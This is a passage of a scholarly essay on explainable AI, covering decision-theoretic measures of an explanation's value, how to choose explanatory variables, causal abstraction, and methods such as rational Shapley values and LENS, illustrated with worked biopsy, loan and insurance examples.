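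## When does an explanation improve a decision?

A relevance score estimates how much an explanation should help someone who reasons well. Researchers need experiments to find out whether it helps actual people, and an experiment that shows little or no benefit is hard to interpret. The explanation may have been bad, people may have ignored it, or the task may have left no room for improvement. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) compares what people achieve with what an ideal decision-maker could achieve on the same task to distinguish these possibilities.

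They begin with a decision task, which has the same parts as Jones's choice about the umbrella: actions, states, probabilities and utilities. Before acting, the decision-maker may see the inputs *X*, the model's prediction *Ŷ* and an explanation *Z*. In their main example, a doctor decides whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy has a utility of 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Skipping it has a utility of 0.5 either way, so she should do one if the chance of disease is above 50%.

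Here is an invented version, in which an X-ray can show a spot, a blur, both or neither, and the four kinds of patient are equally common:

| X-ray | Chance of disease | Best action | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5% | No biopsy | 0.5 |
| Spot only | 30% | No biopsy | 0.5 |
| Blur only | 70% | Biopsy | 0.7 |
| Spot and blur | 90% | Biopsy | 0.9 |

### The benchmark and the baseline

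In the framework, the value of information is the rational benchmark minus the rational baseline. The rational benchmark, $R_V$, is the expected utility of someone who sees the information *V*, knows exactly how it relates to the state and always takes the best action. The rational baseline, $R_\varnothing$, is the highest expected utility she can get knowing only the prior probabilities. In the example, the benchmark for someone who sees the X-rays is the average of the last column, 0.65. The baseline is 0.5, which she gets by never doing a biopsy.

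Guo and colleagues call the difference the theoretic value of explanation:

$$\Delta_{\mathcal{E}} = R_X - R_\varnothing$$

Here the value is 0.15, and it is the same for every explanation because *Z* does not appear in the formula. It measures how much anyone could gain by telling the cases apart, and a researcher can estimate it before recruiting participants. If it is close to zero, an explanation can help only people who do worse than the baseline, and telling them how common the disease is would help them as much.

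We can compare explanations by splitting the theoretic value into two parts. The independent part, $R_Z - R_\varnothing$, is what an ideal agent would gain from seeing the explanation alone. The contextual part, $R_X - R_Z$, is what she would then gain from also seeing the inputs. Suppose the explanation is a heatmap that highlights spots but never blurs. The average chance of disease is 60% for patients with a highlighted spot and 37.5% for the rest, so $R_Z$ is 0.5(0.6) + 0.5(0.5) = 0.55. The heatmap's independent value is 0.05, and the other 0.10 has to come from the X-ray.

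### Why the ideal doctor gains nothing

Proposition 1 in the paper states that an explanation computed from the inputs and the prediction is worthless to an ideal agent who already has both:

$$R_{X \cup \hat{Y} \cup Z} = R_{X \cup \hat{Y}}$$

When the ideal doctor sees an X-ray with only a blur, she puts the chance of disease at 70%. The heatmap is blank, as it is for every X-ray without a spot. She already knew there was no spot, so her estimate stays at 70%. The heatmap doesn't change her estimate for the other three kinds of X-ray either, so her expected utility stays at 0.65.

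The argument works for any explanation of this kind. If a plan uses the explanation, such as "do a biopsy if the heatmap lights up", the ideal agent can follow it without seeing the heatmap, because she can work out from the inputs and the prediction what the heatmap would show. So the explanation can't raise her best score, and it can't lower it either, because she can ignore it. Guo and colleagues derive the result from a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which also covers signals with added random noise, so the random sampling in LIME makes no difference. By the same reasoning, if she has all the model's inputs, the model's prediction can't raise her best score either.

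An ideal doctor who knows the true chance of disease for every possible X-ray doesn't need a model. But a doctor can be rational without knowing what a blur on an X-ray means, and an explanation could teach her. Guo and colleagues' claim that offering people explanations assumes they are irrational is therefore too strong.

### What Alice lacks

Even a perfectly rational Alice can learn from Bob, because she doesn't know the target model. Her file and the bank's refusal are the same whether the bank lends only to wealthy applicants or to anyone who is white or wealthy, but Bob's explanation can differ between the two. The proposition doesn't apply because his explanation also depends on the model, so she can't compute it from the file and the refusal.

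Now suppose the bank gives Alice its model's complete formula. If she had unlimited computing power, she could answer all her own what-if questions about the model, and Bob's explanations of it would again add nothing. With ordinary computing power, she still needs him. His explanations are useful only because Alice doesn't know or can't work out some things about the model. A theory of good explanations therefore has to specify what the asker knows and can compute, since the same explanation may be valuable to one asker and worthless to another.

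Watson and Floridi use priors and a complexity score to allow for what Alice doesn't know and what she finds hard to follow. But they assume that she updates her beliefs without mistakes, so they leave out any errors of reasoning that an explanation might cause or prevent.

Guo and colleagues sketch three kinds of limited decision-maker in an appendix. A misinformed doctor gets a degraded version of the X-ray, perhaps because she overlooks faint marks, and a heatmap helps if it is easier to read. A misoptimising doctor has the right beliefs but sometimes picks the wrong action. An explanation may help her judge whether the model's prediction is correct, and so when to follow it. An uninformed doctor doesn't know how X-rays or predictions relate to the disease. A heatmap is no use to her because she can't tell whether a spot is a good reason for a diagnosis, so she needs a direct statement,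 such as how likely the prediction is to be right.

### What people already use and what they gain

People may already have used the information an explanation offers. To check, Guo and colleagues collect people's decisions without the explanation, $A^H$, and calculate how well an ideal agent could do if she knew only those decisions. The potential human-complementary value is what remains:

$$\Delta_{compl} = R_X - R_{A^H}$$

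Suppose a real doctor does a biopsy only when she sees both a spot and a blur. Then $R_{A^H}$ is 0.25(0.9) + 0.75(0.5) = 0.6, and the remaining 0.05 comes from the patients with only a blur, whom she misses.

The explanation's independent share of this is $R_{A^H \cup Z} - R_{A^H}$, which is zero for the heatmap, although the heatmap is worth 0.05 by itself. Among the patients the doctor leaves alone, the chance of disease is 30% if the heatmap shows a spot and averages 37.5% if it is blank, so an ideal agent who saw the heatmap would leave them all alone too.

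The behavioural value is the change in people's actual average utility when they get the explanation:

$$\Delta_{behavioural} = B - B_{\neg\mathcal{E}}$$

*B* is their average with the explanation and $B_{\neg\mathcal{E}}$ is their average without it, ideally both measured in a randomised experiment. If the heatmap leads the doctor to biopsy everyone with a spot, her average falls from 0.6 to 0.55. If a blank heatmap makes her look again and notice the blurs, her average could rise to 0.65. We can't tell from the benchmarks which will happen.

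### Applying the framework

Guo and colleagues applied the same utilities to hospital records and chest X-rays. The disease was heart dysfunction, inferred from blood tests. The theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly 25% of the baseline. They compared LIME, SHAP and two explanations based on examples: the most similar patient with the same prediction, and the most similar patient with a different one. The examples carried more independent information than LIME or SHAP, but all four explanations fell well short of 0.12, so doctors would still have to get most of the benefit from the patient's own data.

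This analysis used a rule-based program to infer doctors' decisions from radiology reports, and no doctors took part. The explanations added little to those decisions. The benchmark is also less firm than the theory suggests. Every X-ray is unique, so an agent who memorised them all would score perfectly. To avoid this, the researchers grouped similar cases and estimated the chance of disease for each group. A doctor who notices differences within a group could beat the resulting benchmark.

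Guo and colleagues also re-analysed two earlier experiments with real participants. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Showing people heatmaps of important words raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing them similar reviews raised it by 8. In the other, people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive, and none of four kinds of explanation changed accuracy by more than 2 points. Most of these explanations added almost nothing to the information already in people's decisions, and Guo and colleagues say their framework would have predicted the poor result.

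The hotel experiment is a reason to be cautious about such predictions. Heatmaps that highlighted random words raised accuracy by 7 points, with a confidence interval of 3 to 10. The interval for the real heatmaps was 7 to 13. Random highlighting can't show people which words matter, so some of the benefit may have come from something else, such as closer reading. An explanation may therefore help people even if it carries little information. Another reason for caution is that the researchers already knew the results of both experiments.

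Their last demonstration tests explanations of a network's internal workings. They trained one language model on toxic comments and another on harmless ones. The task was to tell from a sample of text whether the model that wrote it had been trained on toxic comments. The explanations described up to five features found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into simpler patterns. The explanations' independent value rose up to three features, then levelled off only about 4% below the theoretic value. Behavioural value was zero with one or two features and rose to 4 percentage points with five. But another language model, Qwen3-14B, stood in for people, so these results are weak evidence about human auditors.

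This task resembles Alice's because the unknown state is a fact about the model. If the features come from the audited model's own activity, they can contain information that the text does not, so even an ideal auditor could learn from them.

### Do explanations help in experiments?

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. They compared people who had AI help with the better of the people alone or the AI alone. On average the combination was worse, by 0.21 standard deviations without explanations and 0.25 with them, and the difference between these two figures was not significant. People with AI help did better than people working alone, by 0.65 standard deviations without explanations and 0.62 with them. Guo and colleagues cite this meta-analysis as evidence that explanations have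 not significantly improved decisions, but they mistakenly describe the 370 effect sizes as "370 studies".

These averages come largely from different experiments with different tasks, so they don't show how adding an explanation would affect a particular task. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed the same 74 papers and found that results with explanations depended on whether participants learned the right answer after each case. With explanations but no such feedback, the human–AI combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, it did 0.3 standard deviations better, but this estimate rests on only 24 effect sizes and its interval includes zero. None of the studies had varied feedback experimentally.

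In a later experiment, explanations had no significant effect on people's accuracy, even though participants learned after each answer whether they were right. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict whether someone had a high income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and most also saw a written explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations made people follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Each person answered only 20 test questions, which may be too few to learn when to trust the AI.

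Whether an explanation improves a decision seems to depend heavily on the task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 people visual puzzles and let them revise their answers twice. Accuracy was 37.0% at first, 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and 48.8% after they saw its explanation, although the explanation made them more confident. On logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, people who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right, while those who also saw its written reasoning got 72.5%, more than the AI's own 60%. They also corrected more of its mistakes, 47.5% compared with 27.5%. Each group had only 20 people, but the difference is large. One possible reason is that readers can check a written argument against the question more easily than they can check a description of a visual pattern.

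The medical evidence is mixed too. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists judged whether skin images showed melanomas or harmless moles. Their balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, was 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7% when they also saw its explanation. Thirty-four dermatologists did better with explanations and 20 did worse. They all saw the same images both times, first without explanations, so seeing the images again may account for some of the gain.

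The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies of how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports gains more often, in 23 of 34 studies. But many of these compared doctors before and after they got AI help. If that help included both a prediction and an explanation, the comparison can't show which one caused any gain.

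Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to design explanations around the decisions people make. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, they adapted SHAP to show how each input affects the value of the information that a prediction adds to people's own judgments. Participants who saw these explanations alongside ordinary SHAP values reduced their errors more than those who saw only ordinary SHAP values or no explanation.

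In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write hints that help people tell whether a person or an AI wrote a text. They first collected 21,263 decisions from volunteers who had seen hints from ordinary models and were right only 51.3% of the time. They used these decisions to build a simulator of how people respond to a hint, then rewarded the language model when the simulated reader was likely to answer correctly. In a new experiment with 693 people, estimated accuracy was 63.7% with the trained model's hints, compared with 51% to 55% with hints from models trained in other ways.

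The experiment had no group without hints, so it doesn't show how much the hints helped overall. One of the comparison models identified the author correctly 85.7% of the time on its own, so people would probably have done much better by copying its answer. Because the training rewarded only correct decisions, a hint could succeed by suggesting the answer, even if it didn't accurately describe how any model had reached it.

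## How should the units of an explanation be chosen?

Bob has to choose his variables, such as strokes instead of pixels, before he can score anything, and his choice limits the what-if questions Alice can ask.

Bob's choice of variables also affects the scores. Suppose a bank refuses anyone whose debts exceed 40% of their income. If Bob uses the ratio of debt to income, he can explain the bank's model with one condition and no errors. If he treats debt and income as separate variables, he has to divide applicants into income bands and give each band its own debt limit. If incomes are spread evenly from €0 to €100,000, and debts are spread evenly from €0 to €40,000 at every income, he needs 25 bands to reduce the error to 1%.

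Watson and Floridi accept that explanations at different levels of abstraction may be incommensurable. For example, one explanation might predict whether the model outputs "1", with an error of 5%, while another predicts which of the ten digits it outputs, with an error of 8%. The second task is harder, so the higher error doesn't make the second explanation worse. But if two explanations predict the same output and are tested on the same images, their error rates are directly comparable, even if one uses strokes and the other pixels. The explanations still differ in which what-if questions they can answer.

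### Does anything go?

Watson and Floridi consider the objection that their game makes explanation a matter of taste. If Alice may choose the variables, the hypotheses and the utilities, perhaps no explanation is really better than another. The objection comes from a philosophical tradition in which each fact has exactly one correct explanation, presumably in terms of fundamental physics.

They reply that such an explanation, even if it existed, would usually be as useless to Alice as the network's complete formula. They also deny that any explanation will do, because once the players have fixed their inputs, each explanation's scores are a matter of fact.

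This is true, but the objection is about the inputs. Bob can still leave race out of his variables, and the accuracy and simplicity of his explanation won't show that it is missing. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, finds the same gap in interventionism generally. High-level features pass the interventionist test for being a cause just as well as microscopic ones do, so the test can't be used to choose between them. To answer the objection fully, the players need a rule for choosing variables.

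### Grouping states by their effects

In *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014) propose grouping two low-level states together if they have the same effect under intervention. This rule does not depend on the asker's interests.

In their example, a black-and-white image may contain a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither, and an observer either responds to it or doesn't. A horizontal bar makes a response more likely. A hidden factor also makes a response more likely, and it happens to put vertical bars in images too. Vertical bars therefore predict a response without causing it. Suppose the chance of a response is 10%, plus 40 percentage points if there is a horizontal bar, plus 30 if the hidden factor is present, as it is half the time:

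| Bars in the image | Response rate in ordinary records | Response rate if an experimenter inserts the image |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 25% |
| Vertical only | 40% | 25% |
| Horizontal only | 50% | 65% |
| Both | 80% | 65% |

The experiment gives only two rates, so there are two causal groups: images with a horizontal bar and images without one.

Nobody could run this experiment on every image, since even a 10-by-10 pixel grid has about 10<sup>30</sup> versions. Chalupka and colleagues prove that if images with the same rate in ordinary records are grouped together, the causal groups can almost always be formed by merging those groups. A researcher can therefore group the images using records and then experiment on one image from each group, which takes four experiments here.

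This fails only when two kinds of image happen to have exactly the same rate. If the hidden factor also added 40 points, images with only a vertical bar and images with only a horizontal bar would both have a rate of 50%, and the researcher would wrongly group them together. Such coincidences have measure zero, so probabilities picked at random have no chance of producing one. But with limited data, rates that are merely close are also hard to tell apart. The researcher would need about 40,000 images of each kind to have a good chance of distinguishing a rate of 50% from one of 49%.

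*Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) extends the method to effects. Two outcomes belong together if every intervention makes them equally likely.

The rule is less helpful for explaining a trained classifier. A classifier normally gives the same image the same label every time, so two images have the same effect exactly when they have the same label. Each causal group is then just the images with one label, and the explanation is that the model output "7" because the image is one of those for which it outputs "7". Bob would still have to find out what those images have in common.

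### Grouping states by what to do about them

The philosopher David Kinney thinks that the right level of detail depends on the decision at stake. Kinney (2018), in *Getting the Details Just Right*, argues that an explanation should include all the information the asker would pay for and none that is worthless to her. He illustrates this with a life-insurance agent who is deciding whether to sell someone a policy. Here is a version with invented numbers, in which the agent gets 0 if she doesn't sell:

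| Client | Share of clients | Chance of dying during the policy | Expected gain from selling, low premium | Expected gain from selling, high premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-smoker | 50% | 1% | 40 | 90 |
| Light smoker | 30% | 8% | −30 | 20 |
| Heavy smoker | 20% | 20% | −150 | −100 |

At the low premium, the agent should sell only to non-smokers. Light and heavy smokers have different chances of dying, so causal feature learning would put them in separate categories, but she should refuse both. Once she knows that a client smokes, knowing how much wouldn't change her decision, so "smoker" is detailed enough.

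At the high premium, the extra detail is worth up to 6 per client to her. If she knows only whether a client smokes, she should refuse all smokers, because selling to one loses 28 on average. Her average gain is then 45 per client. If she knows how much they smoke, she can also sell to the light smokers and raise her average to 51. The best variable therefore depends on the premium, even though the effects of smoking are the same at both premiums.

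Kinney's main opponent on this point is Woodward, who thinks that causal variables should be proportional, meaning that, other things being equal, they should capture as much as possible of what the effect depends on. In *On the explanatory depth and pragmatic value of coarse-grained, probabilistic, causal explanations* (2019), Kinney disputes that when causes only change probabilities, greater proportionality generally makes an explanation more abstract and therefore deeper. In *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, a post on The Brains Blog, Kinney and the psychologist Tania Lombrozo point out that proportionality would favour distinguishing between brands of cigarette if one were slightly more dangerous. But someone who simply wants to avoid cancer may reasonably ignore the difference.

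Woodward replied in the comments that simplifying doesn't always involve a sacrifice. Temperature and pressure capture almost everything about a thin gas's molecules that affects its other thermodynamic properties, so a physicist can use them without consulting anyone's preferences. He found Kinney and Lombrozo's proposal mostly plausible for cases where detail is lost, but wondered how a theory could proceed if everyone makes the trade-off differently. This is less of a problem for Bob, who is explaining to one person whose utilities he knows, than for a regulator with thousands of applicants.

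### Pragmatic causal feature learning

Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, turned this idea into an algorithm. (Watson is also one of the creators of the explanation game.) They argue that the original method can go wrong in two ways, which they illustrate with invented chances of dying at different ages:

| | Before 50 | 50–69 | 70–89 | 90 or later |
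|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokes Marlboro | 2.6% | 25% | 69.8% | 2.6% |
| Smokes another brand | 2.4% | 25% | 70.2% | 2.4% |
| Doesn't smoke | 0.1% | 5% | 94.8% | 0.1% |

The original method separates the two kinds of smoker, although their chances differ by at most 0.4 percentage points. It also groups dying before 50 with dying at 90 or later, because the two are equally likely in every row.

Kinney and Watson replace both rules. Two causes belong together if both give the agent the highest available expected utility, or if neither does. Two effects belong together if the agent values them equally, whatever the cause. In their example, the agent assigns a utility to every combination of smoking habit and age at death, which gives expected utilities of about 1,947 for not smoking, 1,772 for smoking Marlboro and 1,729 for smoking other brands. Neither kind of smoking has the highest expected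 utility, so the rule for causes merges them. The rule for effects keeps early and late deaths apart because the agent much prefers late ones.

The rule for causes is cruder than Kinney's original idea. It produces at most two groups, the best options and all the others, so it can put a slightly worse option together with a disastrous one. In this example, the difference between the brands is about a quarter of the difference between Marlboro and not smoking. If the agent found that he couldn't quit, he would need to know about the brands, which the explanation would have left out.

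The rule also treats the causes as the agent's options, but Alice can't choose her race. Her decision is whether to sue. The value of information suits her case better because it separates what she learns from what she can do.

Kinney and Watson prove a counterpart of the earlier theorem. Outside a set of measure zero, a researcher can group causes that have the same expected utility in observational data, then experiment on one from each group. But with randomly chosen probabilities, two causes will almost never have exactly the same expected utility, so nearly every group will contain a single cause and the researcher will save few, if any, experiments. In practice, the savings come mostly from grouping causes with nearly equal expected utility, which the theorem doesn't cover.

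Their first experiment used 10,000 simulated cases, in which a cause and an effect could each be −2, −1, 1 or 2. The original method merged the causes −1 and 1, which had the same observed effects. The pragmatic method merged the causes −2 and 2, which each had an expected utility of 2.25, and kept −1 and 1 apart because their expected utilities were 4.50 and 7.50. For the effects, the pragmatic method merged −1 and 1, while the original method merged −2 and 2. Each algorithm found the groups its own definition required, but the researchers had built exact ties into the data.

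The second experiment used 13,140 weeks of wind and sea-temperature records from the equatorial Pacific. The original method found four wind patterns, including the ones associated with El Niño and La Niña. Kinney and Watson then invented an agent who strongly prefers sea temperatures near 26°C. For this agent, the pragmatic method found only one distinct wind pattern, an extreme form of the westerly winds that bring El Niño. The agent's preferences can therefore change the groups a great deal, but the experiment didn't test whether using the new groups leads to better decisions.

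Kinney and Watson also consider the objection that their method trivialises discovery because it only restates the agent's interests. They reply that discovery always serves some goal. The objection seems right about effects, because the method groups them by utilities alone and uses no data on how causes affect them. But it seems wrong about causes, since an agent can know exactly how much he likes a sea temperature of 26°C without knowing which winds produce it.

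### Is a more abstract explanation better?

The philosopher Stefan Buijsman gave a different answer in 2022. Like Watson and Floridi, he starts from Woodward's conditions. He emphasises that an explanation needs a generalisation, and that a single counterfactual case helps only if it suggests one. He cites an image classifier that labels a photograph of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel "banana", but gets the label right when the shovel is red or blue. From that fact alone, Alice can infer little about other photographs. She could infer much more from a rule about how yellow objects affect the output.

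Buijsman considers an explanation deeper if its variables are more abstract, it covers more cases or it is more accurate. He objects that the explanation game covers only local explanations of a single model. A rule that held for the models of many banks would be deeper than one that held only for Alice's.

Both accounts can favour "smoker" over a list of brands, but for different reasons. Buijsman's criteria don't depend on a decision, so they rank explanations of smoking the same whether the insurance agent charges a low or a high premium. On Kinney's view, the agent needs a more abstract explanation at the low premium than at the high one. Similarly, a rule about many banks may have no extra value to Alice if she is only deciding whether to sue one of them.

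Depth seems the better guide for a scientist or an auditor who doesn't yet know what decisions the explanation will serve. But depth's three components can conflict. For example, a more abstract variable may be less accurate, and someone then has to decide how much accuracy to give up. If Alice has a particular decision to make, she can use it to settle how much.

Abstraction also needs an upper limit. Suppose a pigeon pecks at anything red or yellow. In *Defining and Evaluating the Degrees of Abstraction in Explanations with Kolmogorov Complexity*, Lemeire and Buijsman (2025) invent the word "redow" for things that are red or yellow. They show that an existing philosophical test ranks "it pecked because the stimulus was redow" above an explanation that names the two colours separately. They think this ranking is wrong, although they would accept "brightly coloured" for a pigeon that pecks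 at all bright colours.

They allow an abstract variable only if splitting it into less abstract ones would make the description longer. Brightness is allowed because a standard colour scheme represents it as a single number, but "redow" is not, because it is just two colours joined by "or". They measure length by Kolmogorov complexity, which no algorithm can compute in general and depends somewhat on the programming language. They therefore use it to compare proposed variables and don't claim to find the best possible one.

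### When the mapping does the work

Another reason to limit how people construct variables is that, without a limit, an explanation can appear to fit almost any model. The evidence comes from causal abstraction, a framework set out in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) for testing whether a neural network implements a simpler algorithm. The test requires researchers to map the network's internal activity to the algorithm's variables.

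The text "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". A simple algorithm could check whether the repeated name is the first or the second, and output the other one. To test whether a network does this, researchers run it on this text and on a version in which the first name is repeated. They use the mapping to find the part of the network's internal activity that is supposed to represent the check, and copy it from the second run into the first. If the network works like the algorithm, its answer should change to "Kristi". The score is the share of such swaps that produce the answer the algorithm predicts.

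Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the mapping may be as complicated as researchers like, a perfect one exists between any network and any algorithm that does the same task, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
2. Every layer of the network keeps enough information to identify the input.
3. Every layer has some state that would lead to each possible output.
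4. The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
5. The network does the task correctly.

Roughly, the second assumption lets the mapping identify which input the network received, and the third lets it choose an internal state that produces whatever answer the algorithm requires. The mapping itself can then perform the algorithm's computation.

In experiments, complicated mappings succeeded even when the fifth assumption was false. Sutter and colleagues used language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a complicated mapping, they matched the name-checking algorithm almost perfectly to models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. With linear mappings, which can only rotate or reflect the internal activity, they came close to a perfect match only once the largest model had finished training. On another task, where the model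 must judge whether two pairs both contain equal inputs or both contain unequal inputs, a complicated mapping scored over 80% on a network with random weights.

In practice, the mappings sometimes failed. One algorithm for the second task scored only about 50% with every kind of mapping, perhaps because even the most complicated one was too small. The mapping for the name task scored badly when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training, so testing on new names can expose a mapping that has only memorised its examples. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a mapping may be. Restricting mappings to linear functions avoids the problem but may miss information that the network stores in other ways.

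The explanation game has a similar gap. Suppose Bob defines a variable called "one-like", which is 1 whenever the target model outputs "1" and 0 otherwise. He then explains that the model outputs "1" if the image is one-like. This explanation has zero inaccuracy. It also has zero complexity, because Alice can predict the output perfectly if Bob tells her the variable's value. The variable's definition contains the whole network, but the game doesn't score definitions. A poor relevance score might exclude the explanation, but it wouldn't show that the definition is at fault.

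The players therefore need a separate limit on the complexity of the mapping. The length of a variable's definition would be a poor measure on its own, because a program that finds a middle stroke among 784 pixels may be long even though Alice can see the stroke at a glance. Bob could instead show her unfamiliar images and ask her to work out the values of his variables. She would do well on "has a middle stroke" and badly on "one-like". But for inputs she can't interpret unaided, such as the activity of thousands of genes, this test would reject useful variables along with empty ones, so Bob would have to limit the length of the definition instead.

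## How do working methods take the asker's beliefs and goals into account?

In the explanation game, Alice supplies a contrast, hypotheses, probabilities and utilities, but Watson and Floridi offer no software that uses them. Watson later helped to build two methods that use some of this information. Rational Shapley values change which people a feature attribution compares Alice with. LENS (Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency) lets her rank possible explanations and keeps the reliable ones she ranks highest.

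### Comparing Alice with the right people

A feature attribution divides up the difference between Alice's score and a baseline, which in SHAP is usually the average score in the dataset. This can answer the wrong question. Suppose a bank's score is 2 points per €1,000 of income minus 3 points per €1,000 of debt, and the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 60. Alice earns €40,000 and owes €10,000, so she scores 50 and the bank refuses her. For a weighted sum like this, with marginal filling, each attribution is the input's weight multiplied by the difference between Alice and the group's average:

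| Comparison group | Average income | Average debt | Average score | Credit to income | Credit to debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | €30,000 | €12,000 | 24 | +20 | +6 |
| Approved applicants | €42,000 | €4,000 | 72 | −4 | −18 |
| Approved applicants with her income | €40,000 | €3,000 | 71 | 0 | −21 |

The first row explains why Alice did better than average, although she asked why the bank refused her. The other two show that debt was the main obstacle. All three rows are correct, but they answer different questions. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that the comparison data are part of what SHAP estimates, so changing them changes the quantity being estimated. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely contain a neutral reference point.

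Watson (2022), in *Rational Shapley Values*, therefore has the asker define a "relevant subspace" of cases to compare herself with. It has three parts:

- The contrast outcome is the set of predictions she wants to compare hers with, such as scores of at least 60.
- The fixed features are ones she wants to keep out of the explanation, such as her age. They normally keep the values in her file, so they get little or no credit.
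- The reference distribution describes how the remaining features may plausibly vary. It can be marginal, conditional or interventional. The interventional version needs causal information, but a rough order is enough, such as age and sex first, then income and savings, then credit.

A counterfactual explanation also compares Alice with people who got a different result. But a single counterfactual may be an arbitrary choice, and she could struggle to make sense of hundreds of them. Attributions summarise that whole group in one number per feature.

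The algorithm first computes attributions against the average and calculates the expected utility to Alice, the user, of seeing them, which Watson calls the reward. It then draws cases from each comparison group that she has proposed and reports a failure if there are none. Otherwise, it computes new attributions and their reward. The algorithm returns the attributions with the highest reward.

### Defendants, patients and a house buyer

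Watson's first experiment used ProPublica's data on about 12,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Because COMPAS is proprietary, he trained a random forest to predict its scores for violent reoffending and explained the forest instead. Black defendants made up 94% of the 264 people with the highest predicted risk, compared with 60% of the dataset. His comparison group was 356 people aged 33 or younger who had a prior offence but a predicted risk in the lower half. With marginal filling, the gap between Black and white defendants in the credit given to race was significantly larger when he used this comparison group than when he used the whole dataset. With the other two kinds of filling, age and prior offences dominated.

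The second experiment used a model of disease progression in 442 diabetes patients. Watson described two hypothetical high-risk patients, Bert and Ernie, with identical records. Bert can't imagine life without bread and pasta, while Ernie eats meat at every meal. They can choose a low-fat diet, which Watson takes to be slightly better for losing weight, or a low-carbohydrate diet, which also lowers blood pressure. Bert's attributions are 94.9 points for body mass index and 29.2 for blood pressure, while Ernie's are 42.6 and 66.9.

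The order reverses only because the two men have different comparison groups. The model treats both men the same way, so Ernie would be wrong to conclude that his blood pressure raises his predicted risk more than Bert's does. He needs to know which group he is being compared with to interpret the numbers correctly.

The credit experiment is the best evidence for the method. Watson trained a model on a standard dataset of German loan applicants and set the approval threshold at a predicted success rate of 74%. The average prediction was 70%, so for the 189 rejected applicants who fell between the two figures, ordinary attributions could only explain why they had scored slightly above average.

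One of them, whom Watson calls Ruth, had a prediction of 73%. Her age had the largest effect compared with successful applicants, lowering her score by 0.168 on the log-odds scale, but she can't change it. The length of her loan, about twice the average for successful applicants, lowered her score by 0.115, while her job raised it by 0.128 and the size of the loan raised it by 0.061. She is about 0.05 short of the threshold, so a shorter loan might be enough to reach it. But a Shapley value averages over many combinations of features, so she should check by running the model with a shorter loan.

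### Does the reward pick a good comparison?

The reward is the same as Watson and Floridi's relevance score, so it also favours explanations that are good news for the asker. Watson imagines a 21-year-old Black defendant deciding whether to sue the makers of COMPAS. The defendant should sue whichever attributions he sees, but Watson counts the new attributions as better because they make him more confident that COMPAS is biased.

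Watson considers the objection that people could search for attributions that suit them. He replies that some comparison groups are empty, that results from very small groups should fail a proper statistical test, and that users have to state which group they chose. These safeguards are sensible, but the algorithm still keeps the most encouraging result. If the defendant tries 20 groups, and each has an independent 5% chance of showing a racial gap by accident, he has a 64% chance of finding at least one. A rational defendant would allow for this search when updating his beliefs, but the formula updates them as if he had computed only the attributions that were kept.

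Watson also states a theorem that rational Shapley values are the only additive attributions that satisfy the standard Shapley conditions and maximise the asker's expected reward. The proof assumes that if another group gave a higher reward, the asker must have specified her own group wrongly. But the definition of a relevant subspace doesn't include utilities, so a group can satisfy it without giving the highest reward. Two groups could also tie. The theorem therefore adds little to the instruction to pick the highest-scoring group.

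A simple fix is to let Alice choose the group through her question, before anyone computes a reward. The lending example needed only a contrast and a fixed income. If the bank then offers several explanations, she can compare them by the value of sample information, which isn't higher just because the news is good.

### Sufficient and necessary factors

Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, look for conditions that nearly guarantee an outcome. They call any yes/no property of a case a factor. They measure each factor within a context, which is a distribution of cases that runs between the asker's file and some reference cases. To explain a refusal, Bob could take Alice's file and swap in various features from approved applicants. For a factor *c* and an outcome *y*, the two measures are:

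$$PS(c,y) = P(f(z)=y \mid c(z)=1)$$

$$PN(c,y) = P(c(z)=1 \mid f(z)=y)$$

The probability of sufficiency, *PS*, is the share of cases with the factor that get the outcome. The probability of necessity, *PN*, is the share of cases with the outcome that have the factor. In the longer journal version of the paper, Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2022) illustrate them with Anne, who wonders whether she needs a degree to get a loan:

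| | Degree | No degree |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 5 | 10 |
| Refused | 45 | 40 |

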